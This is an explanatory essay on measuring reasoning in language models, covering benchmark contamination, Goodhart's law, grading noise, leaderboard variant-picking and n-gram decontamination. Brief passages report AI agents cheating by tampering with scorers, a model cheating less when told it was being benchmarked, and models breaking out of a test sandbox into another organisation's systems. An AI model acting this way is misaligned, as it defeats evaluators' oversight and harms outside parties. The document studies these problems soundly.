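# Measuring reasoning in language models: data contamination, Goodhart's law and metrics for multi-step reasoning

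## What a reasoning benchmark measures and how it is scored

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare how well language models solve multi-step problems. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The usual score is answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final answer is correct, regardless of the steps. Developers cite it as evidence that a model can reason, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, observe that official announcements and model cards often reduce "reasoning performance" to this one number. How well the score supports the claim depends on what was in the model's training data and what the grader checks.

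### How developers build a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody can read that much text beforehand, so web pages containing test problems are included. Competition mathematics is especially exposed. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of school-competition problems and pointed to a public website where anyone can collect many of them.

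In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of worked examples chosen by the developers. These examples can imitate test problems. For *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers had GPT-3.5 write synthetic problems in the style of one benchmark, GSM8K, and fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on them. Its accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 44.6% to 68.2%, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from better arithmetic reasoning and how much from familiarity with one kind of question. The training examples can also include the test problems themselves. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set to get more data for a model that grades solutions. They tested on the other 500 and published the data. Anyone who trains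 on that data and then reports a score on the full MATH test is partly testing on training problems.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is usually the last stage of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes many problems with known answers. Past competitions are an obvious source, but the tests are drawn from them too. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) suggests how large the overlap may be. For its evaluation, the paper filtered 135 questions from the AIME, an American school competition, for contamination. The filter kept all 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, but only 2 of the 30 from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023.

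### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

GSM8K is the easiest of the tests that recur in this literature. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write its roughly 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and described them in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats. Four times 2 is 8 dozen, 8 times 12 is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6 cookies each.

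MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In a typical easy problem, Tom has six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the others red, green and blue, and the solver must count the different pairs he could choose (seven). MATH-500 is the set of 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back.

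The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest that researchers also use as a reasoning benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America invites high scorers from its earlier rounds to answer 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, for a total of 30 questions. According to Vals AI's *AIME* page, the median contestant has historically solved between four and six of the 15.

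All of these tests are now close to useless for ranking the best models. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Vals AI, an independent benchmarking company, has since retired MATH-500 and AIME as saturated. The top scores were 96.4% on MATH-500 in January 2026 and 98.13% on AIME in April. The models of late 2026 can solve far harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. The strongest models can certainly do hard mathematics, but it is uncertain how much of a given model's score on a given test comes from that ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes saturation to better models and probably also to test sets that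 leaked into training data, and a score near 100% doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How graders turn answers into a score

To compute answer accuracy, a program has to find the final answer in the model's text and compare it with the key. Hendrycks and colleagues had models put the answer inside a box command so that the program could find it, and wrote rules for treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Such details can move a score by several points. OpenAI's o3 model scores 94.6% on Vals AI's *MATH 500* page and 99.2% on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page. Both used the same 500 problems, so the 23-problem difference must come from the prompt, the model's settings, the answer-matching code or chance.

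A model's benchmark result can vary between runs because its output is partly random. At each position the model assigns every possible token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the program draws a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the sampling temperature. When *T* is close to 0, the program almost always draws the most likely token, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. At higher temperatures the runs differ more. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct. On small tests, evaluators estimate it by averaging many attempts. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the AIME questions, and *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* reports avg@16, the fraction of correct responses over 16 attempts per question.

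Another metric, pass@k, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in *k* attempts. A question with 4 correct responses out of 16 adds 0.25 to the avg@16 total and 1 to the pass@16 total. The gap between the two metrics can help show why a model fails. Epoch AI, a research group, found that GPT-5 scored 69% on one band of hard competition problems but solved every one of them in at least one of four attempts. It concluded that the model lacked reliability on those problems, not capability.

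Guessing can raise pass@*k* when *k* is large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model's pass@256 on 120 AIME problems was 58.25% at temperature 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. A program that picked integers from 0 to 999 at random would get about 23% of such problems right within 256 tries.

Small tests also have uncertainty from the limited number of questions, which repeated runs do not remove. If a model's true accuracy on AIME-like questions is 90%, the standard error is about √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 percentage points, with 30 questions and 1.3 points with 500. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

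### From a score to a skill

The review's larger concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the skill it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A high score is evidence of multi-step reasoning only if the word problems test that reasoning and exact matching shows whether the model solved them. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence of construct validity. Validity can be weak even when nobody has cheated. AIME contestants, for example, may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose convenient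 numbers, and success on those numbers does not predict success on larger ones.

The argument that a model can reason because it scores 90% is roughly that the problems take several steps of reasoning to solve and the model answered nine in ten correctly, so it carried out those steps and would do about as well on new problems of the same kind. This argument can fail in two places.

A benchmark score may come from something other than reasoning skill. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may only be completing a familiar pattern. If the test problem was in the training data, the model may just recall the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for such shortcuts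 by forbidding a small model to write any steps and collecting its 64 likeliest final answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The researchers favour memorization as the explanation, though the experiment cannot fully distinguish it from a rough sense of what the answer should be. Even if no test problems leak, tuning a model towards a benchmark runs into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

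The other break is that the answer may be right while the steps are wrong. Here is an invented trace for the problem about Beth's cookies:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies.
2. Six dozen is 6 × 12 = 72 cookies.
3. Twelve people share them, so each person eats 72 ÷ 12 = 6.

Step 1 adds where it should multiply, which undercounts the cookies by a quarter. Step 3 uses 12 people instead of 16, also a quarter too few. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 6 is correct and an exact-match grader gives it full marks.

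Researchers call such a solution a false positive and have known about the problem from the start. Cobbe and colleagues mention it for GSM8K, and Lightman and colleagues mention it for MATH. Mang and colleagues sorted the false positives of one small model into six types. Some resemble reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In others, the model finds *x* = −5 where the true value is 5, but its final answer is still correct because the question was about |*x*|. Another type, the "miracle step" of the paper's title, is a muddled derivation that suddenly produces the correct expression. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer rewards all of these as much as a sound solution.

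The rate of false positives depends on the problems and on how a false positive is defined. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, though the rate in the ProcessBench test set reaches 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Definitions also differ. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues put harmless errors in a separate category.

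### What makes a step good or bad

Grading the steps requires deciding what counts as a bad one. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the many overlapping terms and reduced them to four criteria. The examples below of steps that fail these criteria again use Beth's cookies.

| Criterion | What it requires | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The step agrees with the information in the problem | "Twelve people share the cookies." (The problem has 16.) |
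| Validity | The step follows from the problem and the earlier steps without error | "Four batches of two dozen make 4 + 2 = 6 dozen." |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have supplied what the step needs | "Now divide the 96 cookies by 16," as the opening line |
| Utility | The step helps to reach the correct answer | "96 is also divisible by 3." |

A step can fail on one criterion and pass on another. Dividing 96 by 16 in the opening line is incoherent, because the reader can't tell where 96 came from, but valid, because 96 follows from the problem. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier cite two groups of annotators who disagreed on whether the same trivial-looking statements were necessary. The strict definition of validity requires the earlier steps to entail the new one, while the loose definition only requires the new step not to contradict them, so a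 metric that uses the loose definition will pass a step that the earlier steps don't support.

Utility is the easiest to measure by machine. Let *V*ₜ be the probability that a model continuing from step *t* reaches the correct answer. The utility of step *t* is then *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁. If 50 of 100 continuations succeed before the step and 70 of 100 succeed after it, its utility is about 0.2. The calculation requires the answer key and computing time, but no human reader. However, it can reward a mistake. After the first two steps of the faulty trace, a model that correctly divided 72 by 16 would get 4.5 and fail. The false statement that there are 12 people leads to the correct answer, so this ungrounded step has high utility.

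A trace can be grounded, valid, coherent and useful to a reader even if the model arrived at the answer some other way. Faithfulness is the usual word for whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that more papers use the word to mean consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, which they call groundedness and validity.

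## Why a score used as a target stops tracking the skill

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. British officials had observed a stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, but it broke down after they began relying on it in the early 1970s to control the money supply. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of exam results, where once everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, you can no longer learn much about a student from the grade. Both wordings now appear in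 papers on language models, including Singh, Nan and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

Developers publish benchmark scores with each new model and also use them while building it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the teams behind two model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, chose their mixtures of pretraining data through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. A mixture chosen this way suits those benchmarks, even if it contains none of their questions.

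### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a measure stop tracking what it stands for.

Regressional Goodhart happens because no score measures skill alone. Choosing the model with the highest score also selects for everything else that raises scores. The model at the top of a mathematics leaderboard is probably good at mathematics, but it probably also benefited from luck or from questions that happened to suit it.

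Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among models trained on general text, a higher GSM8K score usually goes with broader mathematical ability. For the small model in *TinyGSM*, a high score is weak evidence of broader ability, because its fine-tuning data imitated GSM8K problems. Training a model too hard against a learned score, such as another model's grades, can cause the same failure.

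In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the skill, but raising the measure does not improve the skill. On MATH, for example, capable models tend to box their final answers, as the grader requires. Teaching a weak model to box its answers will raise its score without improving its mathematics.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a goal of their own. If a high leaderboard rank brings customers, a developer has a reason to look for ways to climb without building a better model. Models can also exploit a scorer, for example by tampering with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios and found rates of such behaviour from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates are hard to interpret because *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice,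 2026) reports that, in a quick test, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment but only 7% when the prompt mentioned that it was part of a benchmark.

### How much skill a lead implies

The regressional case is simple enough to work out. Suppose that a model's score *S* is the sum of its skill *K* and a test-specific part *T*. The test-specific part includes luck, familiarity with the format and practice on similar questions. Across models, *K* has mean μ and standard deviation σ_K, while *T* has mean 0 and standard deviation σ_T. If both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, the expected skill of a model with score *S* is

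μ + *r*(*S* − μ), where *r* = σ_K² / (σ_K² + σ_T²).

Here *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. The formula is the ordinary regression of skill on score. Its slope is the covariance of *K* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*, and the covariance equals σ_K² because *T* is unrelated to *K*.

With standard deviations of 10 points for skill and 5 for the test-specific part, *r* is 100/125, or 0.8. A model that scores 20 points above the average is, on average, 16 points above it in skill, and the other 4 points are specific to the test. The same calculation applies to a 20-point lead of one model over another. Suppose that some developers tune their models heavily to the test and others don't, so that the standard deviation of the test-specific part doubles to 10 points. Then *r* falls to 100/200, or 0.5, and the same 20-point lead corresponds to an average lead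 of only 10 points in skill.

The damage comes from uneven tuning. If every developer's tuning added the same 15 points, all the scores would be too high, but the differences between models would stay the same and *r* would still be 0.8. The uneven tuning in the example makes comparisons less reliable. The higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more skilled one about 85% of the time before tuning and 75% afterwards. These percentages rest on the assumption that tuning is unrelated to skill, which may be wrong if, for example, developers of weaker models tune harder to catch up.

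### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

Luck alone can produce a large lead if a developer picks the best of several results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem test, the size of one year's AIME. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. Now suppose the developer tries ten training recipes that all produce equally good models, runs each model once and reports the best score. The maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 14 points too high. The developer would report about 64%, though all ten models have a true accuracy of 50%.

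Real run-to-run noise is usually smaller, because problems differ in difficulty and those the model always or never solves add no noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With that much noise, the bias from picking the best result is still large, and it grows slowly with the number of tries.

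| Equally good models tried | Excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess in points if one run varies by 9.1 | Excess in points if one run varies by 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 | 7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 19 | 10 |

Recipes usually differ in quality, so picking the best score finds some real improvement. Suppose the true accuracies of ten recipes vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best score will be about 9 points above the average recipe, but *r* is only 0.28, so about 2.5 of those points are real. If the developer averages ten runs per recipe, the noise shrinks to 1.5 points and *r* rises to 0.8. The best average will be about 5 points above the mean, and about 4 of those points will be real.

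The random seed, the number that starts the random draws, is only one source of variation. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Switching between two evaluation programs lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the scores gets extra chances at a lucky result, even without meaning to cheat.

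### Published gains on a second test

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how many published gains a fair re-test would reproduce. They ran small open models with the same software, used good settings for each one, and averaged ten runs each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on the 2024 questions before this training. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on competition mathematics, but in the re-test its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the same questions, which isn't a significant improvement.

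Averaging over ten runs removes most of the luck from a score, but it can't correct for developers tuning a model to the 2024 questions. Comparing scores on the two years' tests gives some idea of how much of a gain is specific to one test. The table lists the gains of six models over the models they started from, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
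|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| s1.1 (7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points on the 2024 questions and almost nothing on the 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. But the 2025 questions were also harder for these models. The model they both started from solved 20.7% of the 2024 questions and only 8.7% of the 2025 ones, so a modest improvement may not have been enough to solve more of them. Leaked questions could also explain the pattern, including semantic duplicates, which are the same problems in different words. There are also so few questions that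 solving one more in every run raises the score by 3.3 points.

Supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning traces of stronger models held up better, but its gains can also be limited to some benchmarks. OpenThinker2 scored 22.5 points higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on AIME 2024 and 15 points higher on AIME 2025, but 6.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench, another competition benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the developers' announcement did not include the two tests with lower scores, and suspect that the developers chose training data to suit the tests they did report.

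### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Published papers rarely disclose how many models a team tried before picking one. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, is one of the few places where this practice is visible, although it isn't a reasoning benchmark. Visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into a score for each model.

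Singh and colleagues collected data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased variants on the site, publish the score of the one they preferred and keep the rest private. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

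It is less clear how much this practice raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but give two different results for it, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Their experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

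LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to bias the highest of several scores upward. The intervals extend about 20 points on either side. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena also says that any company may enter as many variants as the site has capacity for. Equal access would make the competition fairer but would still leave the winning scores inflated.

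Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, argues more convincingly that visitors keep voting on a model after its release, and that these new votes quickly correct for the early luck. It promised that whenever a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes do correct for luck, but a company may also have picked the variant that best suits the taste of Arena's visitors. That advantage will persist in the new votes even if the variant is no more capable than the others.

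A model can be trained to suit a test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Without any data from Chatbot Arena, it won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena leaderboard. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the withdrawn scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

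### Practice for the test

A developer can also raise a score by preparing a model for the kind of task in the test, without leaked questions or luck. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by benchmark results. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

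Their study covers 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve of accuracy against pretraining compute, with an extra term for the newer models. At equal compute, the newer models were 7 points ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points ahead on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point.

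To test this explanation, the researchers tried to reproduce the lead artificially. They gave the practice material to some copies of the older models and left other copies unchanged. The copies given the material scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the unchanged copies, close to the lead of the newer models.

Another experiment suggests that memorized questions were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when scored by the probability they assigned to each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

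The newer models' lead on GSM8K may still have reflected a real difference in skill. Fine-tuning on 600,000 worked examples can teach a model more than what the test looks like, and it may have closed the gap by teaching the older models some arithmetic reasoning that the newer ones already had. But the result shows that the lead came from something a developer could add with little effort at the end of training, so the lead was poor evidence of a better way to build models.

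Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models with much less teaching. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. The published scores of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 27 points above the original model's. The gap almost disappeared after both the original and the fine-tuned versions received this training.

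One correct answer can't teach a model much mathematics, so the original model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. The researchers also trained on only half of MATH-500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on having seen the test questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead throughout. Its developers had trained it on the traces of a much stronger model, which fits the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, where supervised fine-tuning had the better record. The models in the main comparison had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models, most of which outsiders cannot retrain in this way.

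### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and one of the researchers behind the 56-model study, accepts most of the case against benchmarks but still defends them. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), introduces him as someone who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges that competition for high scores leads researchers to overfit and gives a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the institute with the same title as the book, he argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong.

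The best evidence is from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Models' accuracies on ImageNet did not carry over to other image collections, even similar ones, but their ranking mostly did. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset built from noisy web data, the designs ranked in the same order.

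The calculation with *r* suggests why. Competitors on ImageNet generally trained on the same images, so years of competition could inflate everyone's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training data and often keep it secret. One model may have been trained far more for a given test than another, and Hardt himself says this threatens the validity of rankings.

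In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance. When they fine-tuned every model on training data for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark, the average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

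The effect is stronger for the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, where agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.84. If both tests measure one skill and differ only in their test-specific parts, *r* rose from about 0.76 to 0.97. A 20-point lead would then imply about 15 points of skill without the equal preparation and 19 with it. These estimates are rough because real tests also differ in the skills they require.

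Rankings of language models therefore contain real information, and much of the disagreement between them comes from unequal preparation. They are less useful for choosing between models of similar ability. The models in this study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and many pairs are so unequal that almost any test would order them correctly. The gaps at the top of a leaderboard are much smaller, and on Chatbot Arena even two copies of the same model ranked several places apart. Hardt also points out that when many tests are combined into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

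Giving every model the same training before the test also changes what a ranking measures. The ranking then reflects how well a model can do after training for the task, which Zhang and colleagues call model potential. A company that plans to fine-tune a model needs to know its potential, but someone who will use the model without fine-tuning it still needs the ordinary score.

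## How test questions and answers reach a model

Contamination happens when information about a test's items or answers reaches a model by a route other than the skill being tested. Keeping a test private blocks only some of these routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types, ordered so that the main remedy for each type does not stop the next.

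| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy that fails to stop it | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | (first in the order) | Keeping the item private, or removing copies from the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Keeping the test private | Tracking sources, or writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Tracking sources | Asking about matters still unresolved when the training data ends |
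| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | Writing new items after the training data ends | Altering items in ways that preserve the skill, or generating fresh ones |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Every remedy applied to training data | Isolating the model and reviewing what it did |

### Leaks through training data

In direct contamination, the test item itself is in the training data. Angulo and colleagues also count translations and rewordings, because keeping the test private would have prevented those leaks too. The cause can be an oversight. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test of 450 logic problems, of which 175 overlapped with the training data because both came from the same collection. The developers had checked their other sources but assumed that this one was only for evaluation. Removing the overlapping problems changed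 the scores of differently trained models by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so the leak also distorted comparisons between them.

Derivative contamination can affect even an unpublished test. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. If the reports are in the training data, a model can recall which gene caused a patient's disease without working it out. Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the score is used to show, since a high score is fair evidence that the model knows the medical literature but weak evidence that it could diagnose a new patient.

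Temporal contamination affects questions that require a prediction. For example, a test might give a model the evidence scientists had before they identified a gene and have it predict which gene it is. A model trained after the discovery may recall the answer instead of predicting it, even if the question is new. When a model scores lower on questions from after its training data ends, researchers often take the drop as a sign of contamination. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found that this drop depends heavily on how writers turn the same material into questions.

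Distributional contamination occurs when the training data contains so many problems of one type that the model can complete a familiar pattern, as in *TinyGSM*. It doesn't require any particular test item to be in the data. New test problems don't help if they follow the old template. Angulo and colleagues recommend altering the items, for example by changing names and numbers, and reporting how much the score changes. This type of contamination is hard to separate from ordinary practice because it overlaps with training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider acceptable.

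### Answers found during the test

A model that can use tools may come across the answer while taking the test. For a coding task, the test environment may already contain the fix, such as in the project's version history. A model that can browse may find a copy of the benchmark online. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model found leaked answers while taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In the version with several agents working together, a check flagged 11 such solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

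Cutting off network access is the main protection, but it can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were attacking the scorer. Tampering with a scorer isn't contamination in this taxonomy, because it gives the model no information about the answers.

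A benchmark's creators cannot rule out acquired contamination in advance, because it depends on what a model can access during a particular run. Whoever publishes the score therefore has to record whether the model had network access and whether anyone reviewed its transcripts.

### What published evaluations disclose

Angulo and colleagues also examined how often published evaluations address the five types. Two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards (reports that developers publish with new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, they noted whether the text fully described, partly described or omitted the controls for each type. The disclosure figures below cover the 38 documents left after exclusions, except for acquired contamination, where they cover 21 because this type requires a model that can reach outside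 information. The agreement figures cover 29 documents that the coders rated after a practice round.

| Type | Full description | At least a partial description | Coders gave the same rating | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

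No document addressed all five types. The 5% for acquired contamination is a single document.

Kappa (κ) measures how much two people agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median κ was only 0.21 across the items, including three others such as whether a document reported results for subgroups. When one coder rated some documents a second time, κ was 0.84, so the coders agreed with each other much less than that coder agreed with their own first ratings.

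Some of the low κ values are misleading. If two coders independently mark 90% of documents as omitting something, they will agree on 82% of documents by chance, so κ can be low even when the coders agree on most documents. That explains the zeros for derivative and distributional contamination, where almost every rating was "omitted". The coders did really disagree about acquired contamination. Of the 18 disputes that remained after a clarification, 10 were about whether the type applied to the evaluation at all. The exact percentages are therefore rough, but the coders mostly agreed about what was missing, and most documents clearly do not address most of these routes.

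### How string matching works

Developers try to prevent direct contamination through decontamination, the removal of training text that overlaps with test items. A common method looks for shared runs of 13 words:

1. Convert the test items to lower case, remove the punctuation and split the text into words.
2. Store every run of 13 consecutive words.
3. Move a 13-word window through each training document, one word at a time.
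4. If a window matches a stored run, delete the document or the passage around the match.

Suppose that a test contains this version of the problem about Beth's cookies:

> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person eat?

The text has 22 words, so it contains ten 13-word runs. The first goes from "Beth" to "among" and the last from "shares" to "eat". An exact copy in the training data would match all ten, but this version would match none:

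> Sixteen friends split Beth's baking evenly. She made four trays, each holding 24 cookies. What is each friend's share?

The two versions have no two consecutive words in common, although the calculation is the same. Replacing only the word "shares" with "divides" would also get past the filter, because all ten runs include "shares".

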